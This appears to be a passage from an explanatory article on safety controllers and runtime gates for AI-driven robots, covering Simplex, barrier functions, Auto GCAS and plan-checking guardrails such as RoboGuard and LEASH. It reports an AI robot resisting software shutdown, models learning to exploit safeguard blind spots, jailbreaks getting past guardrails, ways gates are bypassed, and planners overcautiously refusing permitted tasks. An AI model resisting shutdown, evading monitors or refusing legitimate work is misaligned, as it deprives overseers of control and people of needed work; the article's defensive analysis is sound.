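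Separate controllers can also fail together because they run the same software. The boards in the prototype by Huang and colleagues are well separated electrically, but they have the same type of chip and run the same kind of detector. If the detector on one board misses a patient under a blanket, the detector on the other will probably miss the same patient. The heartbeats and voltage checks won't reveal the error because both boards are working properly.

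ISO 13849-1 uses a points system for protection against common-cause failures, and a design needs at least 65 out of 100 points, as Keyence notes. Building the channels in different ways earns only 20 points, so two identical channels can pass if the designers have separated the wiring and protected it against surges, heat and interference.

A network failure or a bad software update can disable the emergency stops of a whole fleet. If the stop signal travels over the hospital's wireless network, a network failure blocks it for every robot, unless each robot is designed to stop when it loses the connection. Manufacturers sign software updates with a secret update key so that robots will accept them. If one key covers both the AI controller and the safety controller, a thief who steals it can replace the software on both. The estimate of 2.5 failed emergency stops a year assumes that robots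 fail one at a time. The hourly rate behind it doesn't account for a bad update, which could disable the stops on all 10,000 robots in one night.

### Why the ratings don't cover the AI

An hourly failure rate suits faults that occur by chance, such as a cracked solder joint, but not programming mistakes, which are present from the start and cause a failure whenever certain conditions occur. To reduce design errors, IEC 61508 requires methods such as reviews, tests and documented changes, which become stricter at higher safety integrity levels. These methods suit a safety controller because its program is short and rarely changes, and engineers can list nearly everything it should do.

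They suit an AI controller much less well, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training and on images and instructions that no tester has tried. A hospital can therefore use a rating like Doosan's to judge how reliably the arm will stop when someone presses the button, whichever model is operating it, but not how often the model will make that necessary.

The AI can also change how much a safeguard protects. Suppose a developer trains the hospital robot's model to deliver quickly, and every protective stop delays it. Training will favour behaviour that avoids those stops. The model may learn to keep its distance from people, which is safer, or it may learn to reach over a scanner that detects only legs, which is dangerous. The scanner would be working correctly in both cases. Failure calculations treat dangerous situations as events that happen to the machine, so they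 don't account for a controller that learns which situations the safeguard misses.

Putting AI inside the safety controller brings the same uncertainty into a device that should be free of it. Huang and colleagues measured their boards' reaction and fault-detection times, but not how often the detector missed a person. On a separate workstation, they also tested models for detecting unfamiliar objects and hazardous behaviour. These averaged 0.68 and 0.75 respectively, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the object model scored 0.45 on one set of videos. The team presents its hardware as a path towards performance level d and does not claim full certification.

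Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model operating a robot dog interfered with a software shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ten trials are too few to give a precise rate, since 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 percent. But even a few cases show that a stop the AI can edit depends on the AI's cooperation. Telling the model to allow shutdown made interference less common in simulation but did not eliminate it, so an instruction is not enough. The program that carries out a stop should be stored where the AI controller has no write permission.

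The experiment tested a software shutdown, so it provides no evidence that an AI can defeat separate safety hardware. A model that can rewrite a file on its own computer has no comparable way to reconnect two electrical contacts that a nurse has just opened.

### How people weaken the separation

People disabled safeguards long before robots had AI. A survey of metalworking firms, published in 2006 by the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated that workers had bypassed about 37 percent of the protective devices on their machines, permanently or temporarily. Workers usually do this to get the work done, because a guard that stops the machine during cleaning or adjustment slows them down every shift. Staff whose hospital robot keeps halting have the same reason to shrink the area its scanner monitors. A safety controller with fewer false alarms therefore protects people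 better, because they are more likely to leave it switched on.

Engineers sometimes disable a safeguard for technical reasons. In March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Volvo had enabled Uber to design the car so that this braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the companies gave two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for which system took priority if both sent braking commands.

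Uber's software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms. Even after that delay, Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if doing so would only reduce the force of a crash and not prevent it.

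Volvo later simulated its own system's response to 20 variations of the woman's path and speed. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour (16 km/h) in the other three. In the real crash, it was travelling at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h). Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensor performance, so the true benefit might have been smaller. In the simulation, Volvo's system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognized the emergency, so most of the difference probably came from braking at once instead of waiting.

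The human operator was meant to be the remaining safeguard. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of a mobile phone, and lists Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. The brake module could not assign priority between commands. A two-channel safety controller avoids this problem because either channel can remove torque and nothing the AI controller sends can restore it. Sensors can still interfere with each other, so engineers have to rule this out before installing two systems side by side.

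Commercial pressure can weaken separation too, according to a lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, filed the complaint in federal court on 21 November 2025, Bloomberg Law reports in *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) summarizes the complaint, including allegations that Figure dropped certification of its robots' emergency stop and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance. The complaint also states that Figure had no formal safety procedures when Gruendel arrived, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*.

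Figure denies the allegations. The company says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will disprove the claims in court, as Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. There were no public reports of a ruling by early December 2026, so the claims remain unproven. Even if the claim about certification is true, the button may have worked well. But when a stop is uncertified, customers have only the manufacturer's claim about its failure rate.

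Outsiders can also attack a safety controller directly. In 2017 intruders put malicious software, now known as Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down and nobody was reported hurt. The controllers were separate, purpose-built devices, but the intruders reached them through the plant's network. A separate controller is independent of the AI only if neither the AI nor anyone who takes over the AI's computer can load a new program onto the controller.

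For the hospital robot, the manufacturer could require a technician to turn a physical key on the robot before the safety controller accepts new software. This would protect the safety controller against a stolen update key or an AI controller with network access. But correcting a mistake in the safety program would be slow, because a technician would have to visit all 10,000 robots. Until then, each robot would run with the known fault or stand idle.

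## Gates that limit motion

The hospital robot's safety controller intervenes only when someone presses the button or the scanner detects a person. The rest of the time, the AI controller can set any speed and direction the motors allow. A safety gate, by contrast, checks every target before it reaches the motors, at a rate of 50 targets per second.

### What makes a gate persistent

A gate protects people only if every command goes through it. Robots often accept commands by several routes, such as a network connection for the AI, a service port for technicians and a handset for manual driving. If the motor drives take commands directly from all these routes, an AI controller that reaches the service port bypasses the gate. Builders can prevent this by wiring the drives only to the gate.

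A gate's block also has to stay in force after the program that triggered it is restarted or replaced. Suppose the gate blocks all movement because the AI controller has repeatedly requested full speed towards a patient. If the gate keeps the block only in working memory, a restart clears it, and if it ties the block to one model, installing a new model clears it. Under persistent gating, the robot stores the block in memory that survives a loss of power and that the AI controller can't write to, and only an authorized person can clear it. Small corrections don't need to persist. A robot that slowed down for a visitor can speed up once the visitor has gone, because the gate will apply the same rule to the next command.

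An emergency stop also latches, but someone has to notice the danger first, and after a reset the AI controller can use its full range of speeds again. The gate's limits apply before anything goes wrong and stay in place after a reset. The gate is more complex, though. A stop button needs little more than two contacts and some wire, while a gate needs the positions of the robot and the people and has to calculate correctly every time. When it can't complete a check, it should reject the command, which engineers call failing closed, and leave the robot to its fallback.

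Engineers call the general method run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a gate that works the same way whether a human, a conventional program or a neural network is in control. Engineers don't have to verify the gate again each time they change the controller, which matters for a robot whose AI model may change every few weeks. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

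### Simplex: handing over while recovery is still possible

A gate that waited until the robot was about to touch something would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour (160 km/h) two feet (60 centimetres) from a wall, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't be stopped in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule now, from the safe set, which contains only those from which the machine can keep obeying the rules.

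The Simplex architecture uses this distinction to decide which of two controllers operates the machine. One is complex and capable, and may contain neural networks, while the other is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor, called the decision module, switches between them at the boundary of the recovery region. *Certified Control* (2021) defines this region as the states from which the simple controller can always regain control without leaving the safe region.

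Suppose the hospital robot is travelling at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second and someone has parked a bed across the corridor. The simple controller can only brake in a straight line, and it needs 0.90 metres to stop. Each time the AI controller sends a target, the monitor works out where the robot could be at the next check, 3 centimetres further on. If the simple controller could still stop the robot from there, the monitor passes the target. Otherwise the simple controller takes over and brakes. The handover therefore happens 0.93 metres from the bed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calculates this extra distance in general by shrinking the recoverable region by the fastest possible change in the machine's state multiplied by the time between checks.

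If the robot starts in a recoverable state, and the monitor passes each command only if it leads to another recoverable state, the simple controller can always recover the robot.

One formula describes the states from which a braking cart can recover. A humanoid's recoverable states are much harder to calculate because they depend on its pose, its momentum and where it can put its feet. Formulas engineers prepare in advance are quick to check, but the guarantee is only as accurate as the calculation behind them, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). If that calculation is too restrictive, the monitor also interrupts safe manoeuvres.

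*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks safety while the system runs instead of verifying the backup controller in advance. The monitor accepts a new command only if it comes with a complete backup plan that the monitor has just found safe, and it keeps the last good plan in case the next one fails. In a simulated group of F-16s flown by neural networks, this prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

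The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. If the monitor's computer hangs, something else, such as a watchdog timer on the safety controller, has to stop the robot.

### Control barrier functions: the closest allowed command

Simplex replaces the AI controller's command entirely, so a robot can go from full speed to full braking in one step. A control barrier function filter changes the command as little as it can. At every check it solves an optimization problem, which *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) sets out in similar notation:

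minimize ‖u − û‖²

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + γ(h(x)) ≥ 0

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the state of the robot and its surroundings, here the distance d to a person and the robot's speed v.
- û is the command that the AI controller requested, and u is the command that the gate sends instead.
- ‖u − û‖² is the squared difference between the two commands.
- h is the barrier function, a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside.
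- f(x) describes how the state changes without a command, and g(x) how strongly a command changes it.
- ∇h(x) is the gradient, which gives the change in h for a small change in each part of the state.
- γ is a function that equals zero when h is zero and grows with h.

The product in the second line is the rate at which h changes under the command u. Far from the edge of the safe set, γ is large and h may fall quickly. At the edge, γ is zero, so the gate accepts only commands that keep h from falling. A steeper γ lets the robot approach faster and brake later.

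For the hospital robot, h can be the distance left over, beyond a margin of 0.3 metres, if the robot braked at once. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 1.5 metres per second squared, the stopping-distance formula gives:

h = d − 0.3 − (0.1v + v²/3)

Suppose the robot is about to set off, a person is standing 1.0 metre in front of it, and the AI controller requests 1.5 metres per second. At that speed h would be 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.90 = −0.20, so a stop would end 20 centimetres inside the margin. The gate looks for the speed closest to 1.5 at which h is not negative:

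0.1v + v²/3 = 0.7, so v ≈ 1.31 metres per second

If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, they keep coming for the whole 0.1 + v/1.5 seconds that the robot needs to stop. The gate has to subtract that distance as well:

0.1v + v²/3 + 1.6 × (0.1 + v/1.5) = 0.7, so v ≈ 0.41 metres per second

The same equations give the limit at other distances. The gate never raises the speed above the 1.5 metres per second requested.

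| Distance to the person | Limit if the person stands still | Limit if the person walks towards the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.64 m/s | 0.03 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.31 m/s | 0.41 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.50 m/s | 0.74 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.50 m/s | 1.02 m/s |
| 3.0 m | 1.50 m/s | 1.50 m/s |

When the person is walking, the gate guarantees only that the robot will have stopped by the time the two are 0.3 metres apart, so the person can still walk into it.

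A moving robot can't change its speed instantly, so the full problem limits how fast h changes. If the command u is an acceleration and the person stands still, the constraint becomes −v − (0.1 + v/1.5)u + γ(h) ≥ 0. At the edge of the safe set, a robot moving at 1.31 metres per second must brake at 1.35 metres per second squared or more. Its brakes can deliver 1.5, so an allowed command exists. A poorly chosen h, such as the bare distance to the person, could require braking that no motor can provide. According to *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024), the main challenges in using such a filter are finding a workable barrier function and respecting the motors' limits.

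A filter can also keep a robot safe but prevent it from finishing its task. If the AI controller keeps requesting a straight line to room 12 and a bed blocks the corridor, the closest allowed command may be to stand still, because every detour differs more from the request. In simulations in *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (2021), robots got stuck at stable points in front of obstacles, so a robot given a small push returned to the same spot. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) confirms that staying in the safe set doesn't ensure that the robot reaches its goal. The AI controller has to detect the blockage and request another route. Otherwise, staff have to move the bed.

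### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The motion gate with the longest record in service is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has protected F-16 pilots since 2014. It overrides a human pilot, as a robot's gate would override an AI controller. When the flight computer predicts a collision with the ground, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, according to the US Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a 2023 crash.

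Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 (5,200 to 2,400 metres) in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. At the third call the system acted, levelling the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground.

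The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin, the developer, lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s on its *Auto GCAS* page. The head of the company's Israeli division said in December 2026 that the system had saved at least that many, when announcing that Israel would buy it (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). But the F-16 total was already 12 in April 2022, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022), so the published count may be out of date.

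The Air Force Safety Center also counts three F-22s as saved. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing*, Lockheed Martin accepts only one of these as a definite save. Such disagreements arise because nobody can replay a flight without the system. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have crashed, but a disoriented pilot might have recovered alone.

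Before the system entered service, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. This means the true failure rate was probably below 0.2 percent, at least in conditions like those of the tests.

Auto GCAS solves an easier problem than a safety gate on a hospital robot does. The ground doesn't move, the aircraft carries a map of it, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. In a hospital corridor, people change direction, and no map shows where they will be.

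DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had AI programs fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a human pilot's F-16 in 2023 and 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*. Breaking Defense (2024), citing a DARPA video, reports that the team wrote safety rules into the AI pilot's software, sometimes changing the flight software within a day, and that the aircraft never broke the norms human pilots follow for safe flight. Safety pilots on board could also disengage the AI independently. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, machine learning had previously been off limits in flight partly because it lacked independent control.

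The safety pilots never had to take over in 21 test flights, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. That is encouraging, but the true takeover rate could still be as high as one flight in seven. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that an AI on the same aircraft detected and evaded a simulated missile in late 2025. These results are better evidence about the AI's flying than about the gate. A gate is only really tested when the AI requests something dangerous, as the neural networks in the simulation by Mehmood and colleagues sometimes did. Evidence of how gates handle such requests on working robot arms, humanoids and delivery robots would be more relevant to a hospital than trouble-free flights, however many there were.

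### What the guarantee assumes

The proof behind a gate applies to a mathematical model of the robot, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it no longer holds when the real machine differs significantly from the model. In the example with the standing person, the robot takes 0.70 metres to stop from 1.31 metres per second. If the person is 30 centimetres closer than the scanner measures, no margin is left.

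Even when the distance is accurate, the gate's speed limit depends on an assumption about what the person will do next. If the gate allows 1.31 metres per second while the person is standing still, and the person then steps forward at 1.6, the robot will still be moving at about 0.9 metres per second when they meet, even if it starts to react at once. A cautious installer can set the limit on the assumption that anyone might start walking. The robot then passes every bystander a metre ahead at less than a third of the speed, which gives staff a reason to ask for a looser setting.

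Missing data can disable a gate completely. On 6 May 2023 an F-16C took off into cloud from Osan in South Korea. About 11 seconds later a partial loss of electrical power cut off its navigation data, and the pilot's main display began to show a false horizon. Auto GCAS depends on the same data and reported a failure, so it did not act when the disoriented pilot flew towards the ground. The pilot ejected 710 feet (216 metres) up with minor injuries, and the $29 million aircraft crashed in a field. The power loss was a common-cause failure, because it misled the pilot and disabled the gate at the same time. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so a gate without data has to leave the pilot in control, whereas a gate on a hospital robot can keep the robot from moving.

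Extra sensors help only if they fail for different reasons, as is true of the two channels of a safety controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours combining different algorithms or types of sensor, so a laser scanner and a camera make a better pair than two cameras.

The brakes must also be as strong as the gate assumes. If a wet floor halves the hospital robot's braking to 0.75 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.27 metres to stop from 1.31 metres per second. The person is only 1.0 metre away, so the robot hits them at about 0.64 metres per second. The correct limit on that floor is 0.95 metres per second. The gate can use this lower limit everywhere, which slows the robot on dry floors, or it can measure the grip, which adds another sensor whose readings may be wrong.

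Finally, a gate prevents only the hazards that someone wrote into it. Auto GCAS compares an aircraft's path with a map of the ground, so it does not prevent mid-air collisions, which NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) lists among the main causes of fatal F-16 accidents. A hospital robot whose barrier function contains only the distance to people could obey every limit and still roll down a staircase. Engineers can add functions for stairs and trailing drip lines, but each addition leaves fewer allowed commands, and there may be none when a visitor is in front of the robot and a trolley is approaching from behind. A learned model that predicts the consequences of a movement could cover hazards nobody listed, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that a confident but wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look certified.

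### A new body needs a new gate

A gate can stay the same when the AI model changes, but it has to change with the robot's body because its formulas contain the robot's braking strength, reaction time, shape and sensor positions. If an operator copied the hospital robot's gate onto a heavier cart with half the braking strength, the cart would collide as the robot did on the wet floor, even with every program working as designed. A new arm on the same cart could reach past a margin measured from the old bumper.

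An AI model is much easier to move to a new robot body than a safety gate is. A few hours of data can be enough to adapt the model, while the gate needs new measurements, a recalculated safe set and new tests. An operator in a hurry could have the AI running on the new body well before anyone has checked the gate. One way to prevent this is to store the approved body's identity in the gate and have the gate block all movement on any other body.

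Adapting Auto GCAS can take years even between versions of the same aircraft, as it has with Taiwan's F-16s. The system needs digital flight controls, and Taiwan's older jets have analogue ones, so Lockheed Martin had to develop a hybrid flight computer and new software. According to NOWnews, talks on installing it began in 2018. In January 2026, two days after another of these jets crashed into the sea, Taiwan's defence minister promised that installation would start by the end of that year and finish by the end of 2027, if testing went well.

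## Gates that check what the AI plans to do

Suppose the hospital robot carries a cup of tablets to bed 4 and sets it down gently, well clear of everyone, but the tablets belong to the patient in bed 5. As with Barez's kettle, the harm can't be detected from the movement, so a barrier function passes every command. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about robot arms, which can follow a path without collisions and still put a phone in a bowl of water.

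Whether an action is harmful can depend on what happened earlier. In one simulated task, a user asks a robot arm to put a sleeping pill into a grandmother's milk and adds that she must never take more than one a night. Two requests later, the user asks for another pill. The arm would make the same movement both times, so only a check that takes the first pill into account can stop the second.

### From a proposal to a decision

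A gate can catch such errors if it checks the plan while it still consists of named actions, such as "take cup 12 to bed 4", before these become motor targets. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the AI can only request skills from a list. Each skill comes with a description of its inputs, the permissions it needs, its risk level and whether the robot can undo it. The gate compares the request with written rules and the current surroundings, then allows the action, changes it (for example, by slowing a grasp near people), refuses it or asks a person.

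*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that asking a person too often can overwhelm operators and slow the robots down, even though asking seems the safest choice. If twenty hospital robots each make six deliveries an hour, with ten checks per delivery, the gate makes 1,200 checks an hour. If it refers only one in fifty to a nurse, the nurse gets a question every two and a half minutes.

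### RoboGuard: rules turned into formulas

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, a gate that uses a language model to interpret the rules and an ordinary program to enforce them. An engineer writes the rules in plain language. The team's main tests used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. The robot supplies a map of places, the objects and people at each, and the routes between them. From the rules and the map, the language model writes formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For the hospital robot, two such formulas might be:

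G ¬goto(records_room)

¬hand_over U scan_label

G means "always", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The robot must never go to the records room, and it must scan the label before it hands anything over.

The enforcing program checks the plan action by action. If the plan satisfies the formulas, the program leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the program replaces it with a plan that satisfies them. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan satisfies the formulas whatever the AI proposed. The proof does not cover the translation of rules into formulas, where the remaining failures occurred. In some tests, the language model had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. If the model misses this, the program correctly enforces an incomplete set of formulas.

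The team tested RoboGuard with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. In simulation, the strongest produced unsafe plans in 92.3 percent of attempts without the gate and 2.3 percent with it. On a real wheeled robot, the gate reduced the rate from 100 percent to zero across 35 attempts, and the robot still completed all its safe tasks. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 percent. The 35 prompts were also rewordings of requests for only seven harmful behaviours.

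In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a much weaker result when they compared RoboGuard with five other gates in a simulated household. The table shows how often attacks led to harm, averaged over five kinds of attack, and how long each gate's own checks took during a safe task.

| Gate | How it decides | Attacks that led to harm | Checking time per task |
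|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% | |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules, applied to each action | 35.6% | 0.00 s |
| RoboGuard | Formulas written by a language model, applied to the plan | 23.9% | 7.6 s |
| Llama Guard | Trained classifier, applied to the instruction | 20.1% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard | Trained classifier, applied to the instruction | 19.7% | Under 1 s |
| MADRA | Debate between several models about the instruction | 13.4% | 9.7 s |
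| RoboSafe | Checks written by a language model, applied to each action | 5.8% | 22.8 s |

RoboGuard halved the harm in these household tasks, but it prevented nearly all harm in its designers' tests. The tasks may explain much of the difference. The designers used a wheeled robot that could only drive and inspect things, so a formula could prevent most harms by ruling out a place or an object. The household tasks included risks of fire, electric shock and poisoning, which depend on what the robot does with the objects it picks up. A robot that hands out medicine is closer to the household robots than to the wheeled one.

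RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it also blocked 91 percent of safe instructions. With RoboSafe, the robot completed 11 percent of its safe tasks, compared with 65 percent without a gate. Camera images made both classifiers worse, although a gate would need them to read a medicine label. When Llama Guard checked plans, it missed 44 percent of the attacks when given only text and 66 percent when also given an image. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects may outweigh the warning signs in the text.

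### LEASH: three checks during a task

LEASH, published in November 2026, checks whether the robot may proceed at three stages, using current camera images each time. A task gate checks the user's instruction before planning starts. An action gate checks each action the AI planner proposes. A commit gate pauses a longer skill for another check just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something, because the scene may have changed since the action gate approved the movement. For example, someone may have put a hand under a knife the robot is holding. Each approval is a lease for one task, action or operation, so the planner never has standing permission to move the arm.

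The gates use a decision model, which returns a score instead of text. It rates the safety of each proposal from 0 to 1. A proposal must score above 0.5 to pass the task or action gate, and above 0.3 to pass the commit gate. The planner and the gates share 13 written rules, one of which covers medication limits and allergies.

Zhu and colleagues tested six general-purpose models as planners. They ran 92 tasks three times each in simulation and 13 tasks once each on a real robot arm. They counted a run as harmful if it caused damage or probably would have without intervention, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand.

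| Planner | Harmful runs in simulation, without and with LEASH | Harmful runs on the real arm, without and with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% and 0% | 2 and 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% and 1.4% | 5 and 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% and 5.8% | 2 and 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 and 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% and 12.7% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 and 5 of 13 |

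Zero in 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21 percent, so the simulation is the stronger evidence. The planners without LEASH also had no safety rules, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the gates from that of the rules. The rules probably mattered a great deal, because in simulation the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe instructions, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest.

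The improvement was smaller for planners that often ignored the rules. With GPT-6 Luna as the planner, at least 25 unsafe actions passed the action gate. Some harm also came from clumsy movement, such as hitting the table, which a motion limit is better suited to prevent.

When the action or commit gate refuses a proposal, it blocks only that proposal, and the planner can try another. This lets useful tasks continue, but it also gives an unsafe plan several chances to pass. If a gate wrongly approved 5 percent of unsafe proposals, the chance of it approving at least one of ten independent unsafe proposals would be about 40 percent. Persistent gating would reduce this risk if it blocked further attempts after a set number of refusals.

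Some models were too cautious for hospital work even without a gate. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused to put even the first, permitted pill into a drink. Refusing every tablet would prevent a robot from giving a patient the wrong one, but nurses would still have to do the medicine round. On the real arm, no planner safely completed either of two tasks that involved moving a blade near a mannequin's hand. Four of the five planners mostly refused to start, although they readily moved a cup around a phone.

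### Watching after approval

An action can become unsafe after a gate has approved it, so Qin and colleagues add a watcher that monitors force, speed, location and progress while the robot works. They also add a recovery manager that can pause the robot, retry the action or return the robot to an earlier safe position. They simulated an arm on a wheeled base and ran 1,000 trials with each of six methods. Half the trials included a request for an unauthorized action. In the other half, something went wrong during an approved action, such as the arm pressing too hard or a person coming close.

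| Method | Unauthorized actions intercepted | Violations detected during execution | Violations after which the robot continued unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| Filter modelled on AutoRT, which screens tasks against a written "robot constitution" | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
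| Two-stage gate modelled on RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Qin and colleagues' gate and watcher | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% |

Three methods intercepted the same 96.2 percent because they used the same basic rule checks. The simulation left out RoboGuard's language model, so the result is weak evidence of how the real RoboGuard would perform. The remaining 3.8 percent were mostly actions acceptable in one setting but not in another, such as a skill approved for simulation but requested on a real robot. None of the methods refused a permitted request. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the clear line between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation, and expect false refusals in real use.

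The new design does better in the last two columns, but the 61.3 percent results largely from the simulation's settings. The researchers set the watcher's chance of noticing a violation at 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent in the four environments, an average of 60 percent. When they varied this setting from zero to 100 percent, detection rose from zero to 96.4 percent. The experiment shows what a watcher of a given quality would achieve, but nobody has yet measured how reliably a watcher on a real robot would notice violations.

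In the main test, the robot kept working unsafely after more than a fifth of violations. The watcher was worst at noticing people who came too close. It detected 24.8 percent of these cases, because it responded to people only in the environment where the robot was meant to share space with them. In a hospital, the watcher could not replace the laser scanner and its independent safety controller.

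### Which hazards can wait for a check

Checks based on fixed rules are fast. Those that Qin and colleagues ran before each action took less than a millionth of a second, although messages between programs on a real robot would add a few ten-thousandths of a second. Checks that have to interpret a scene take much longer. In early tests of LEASH, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Luna needed about 20 seconds per check, and a task required ten or more checks. That would add over three minutes to tasks that took about four minutes on average. Zhu and colleagues therefore switched to decision models, which take 1.5 to 2 seconds per check, compared with about 12 seconds for GPT-6 Luna in later measurements.

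With the faster checks, the average run took 249 seconds, compared with 245 without LEASH. Ten checks alone would take at least 15 seconds, so runs that ended early after a refusal probably offset some of the delay. The faster checks were somewhat less accurate. Jev, the default decision model, judged 81 percent of instructions correctly, compared with 86 percent for GPT-6 Luna.

At its top speed, the hospital robot travels 30 metres during a 20-second check and about 3 metres during a 2-second check. Even the faster check is too slow to respond to a visitor who steps out of a doorway, a cup that slips from the gripper or a humanoid that loses its balance. The safety controller or a gate on motion must handle these hazards.

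A slow check works when the hazard exists before the robot moves and waiting does no harm. For example, a robot delivering tablets can wait 20 seconds in the store room while the gate checks the patient, the medicine and the dose. The gate can check again at the bedside while the robot holds the cup still before releasing it. But if that check takes 2 seconds, the robot acts on an image that is 2 seconds old, and a patient can reach under the gripper in that time, so a fast sensor still has to monitor the gripper as it opens.

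The gate also needs a plan it can interpret. A chunk of 50 motor targets, for example, doesn't identify the medicine. A gate can approve the instruction "pick up the blue cup" before a vision-language-action model carries it out, but it can't determine from the motor targets whether the model has reached for a white cup instead. LEASH's commit gate covers only gripper opening and pouring, so it can miss other hazards within a long skill.

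### Certificates that hold for any controller

Test results for a plan-checking gate used with one AI model may not apply to another. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (October 2026) proposed a gate whose safety certificate remains valid when the model changes. They designed it for software agents, which act by calling programs, and have not tested it on robots.

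Engineers first describe each situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to change files. The gate lists the actions allowed in each situation. Logs of earlier work show how often each action led to each outcome. From these, the method calculates the highest probability of harm that any controller could cause within a fixed number of steps using only the allowed actions:

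Vₖ(s) = max over a in D(s), max over q in C(s,a), of Σ q(s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′)

- Vₖ(s) is the upper limit on the probability of harm in situation s with k steps left. It is 1 if harm has already occurred and 0 after a safe stop. With no steps left, it is 0 in every other harmless situation.
- D(s) is the set of allowed actions, and a is one of them.
- C(s,a) contains every set of outcome probabilities q that is still plausible given the logs.
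- s′ is the next situation, and Σ adds up the results for all possible next situations.

The method removes actions from D(s) until the limit is low enough. Because it always assumes the worst allowed action, the result doesn't depend on which model chooses the action.

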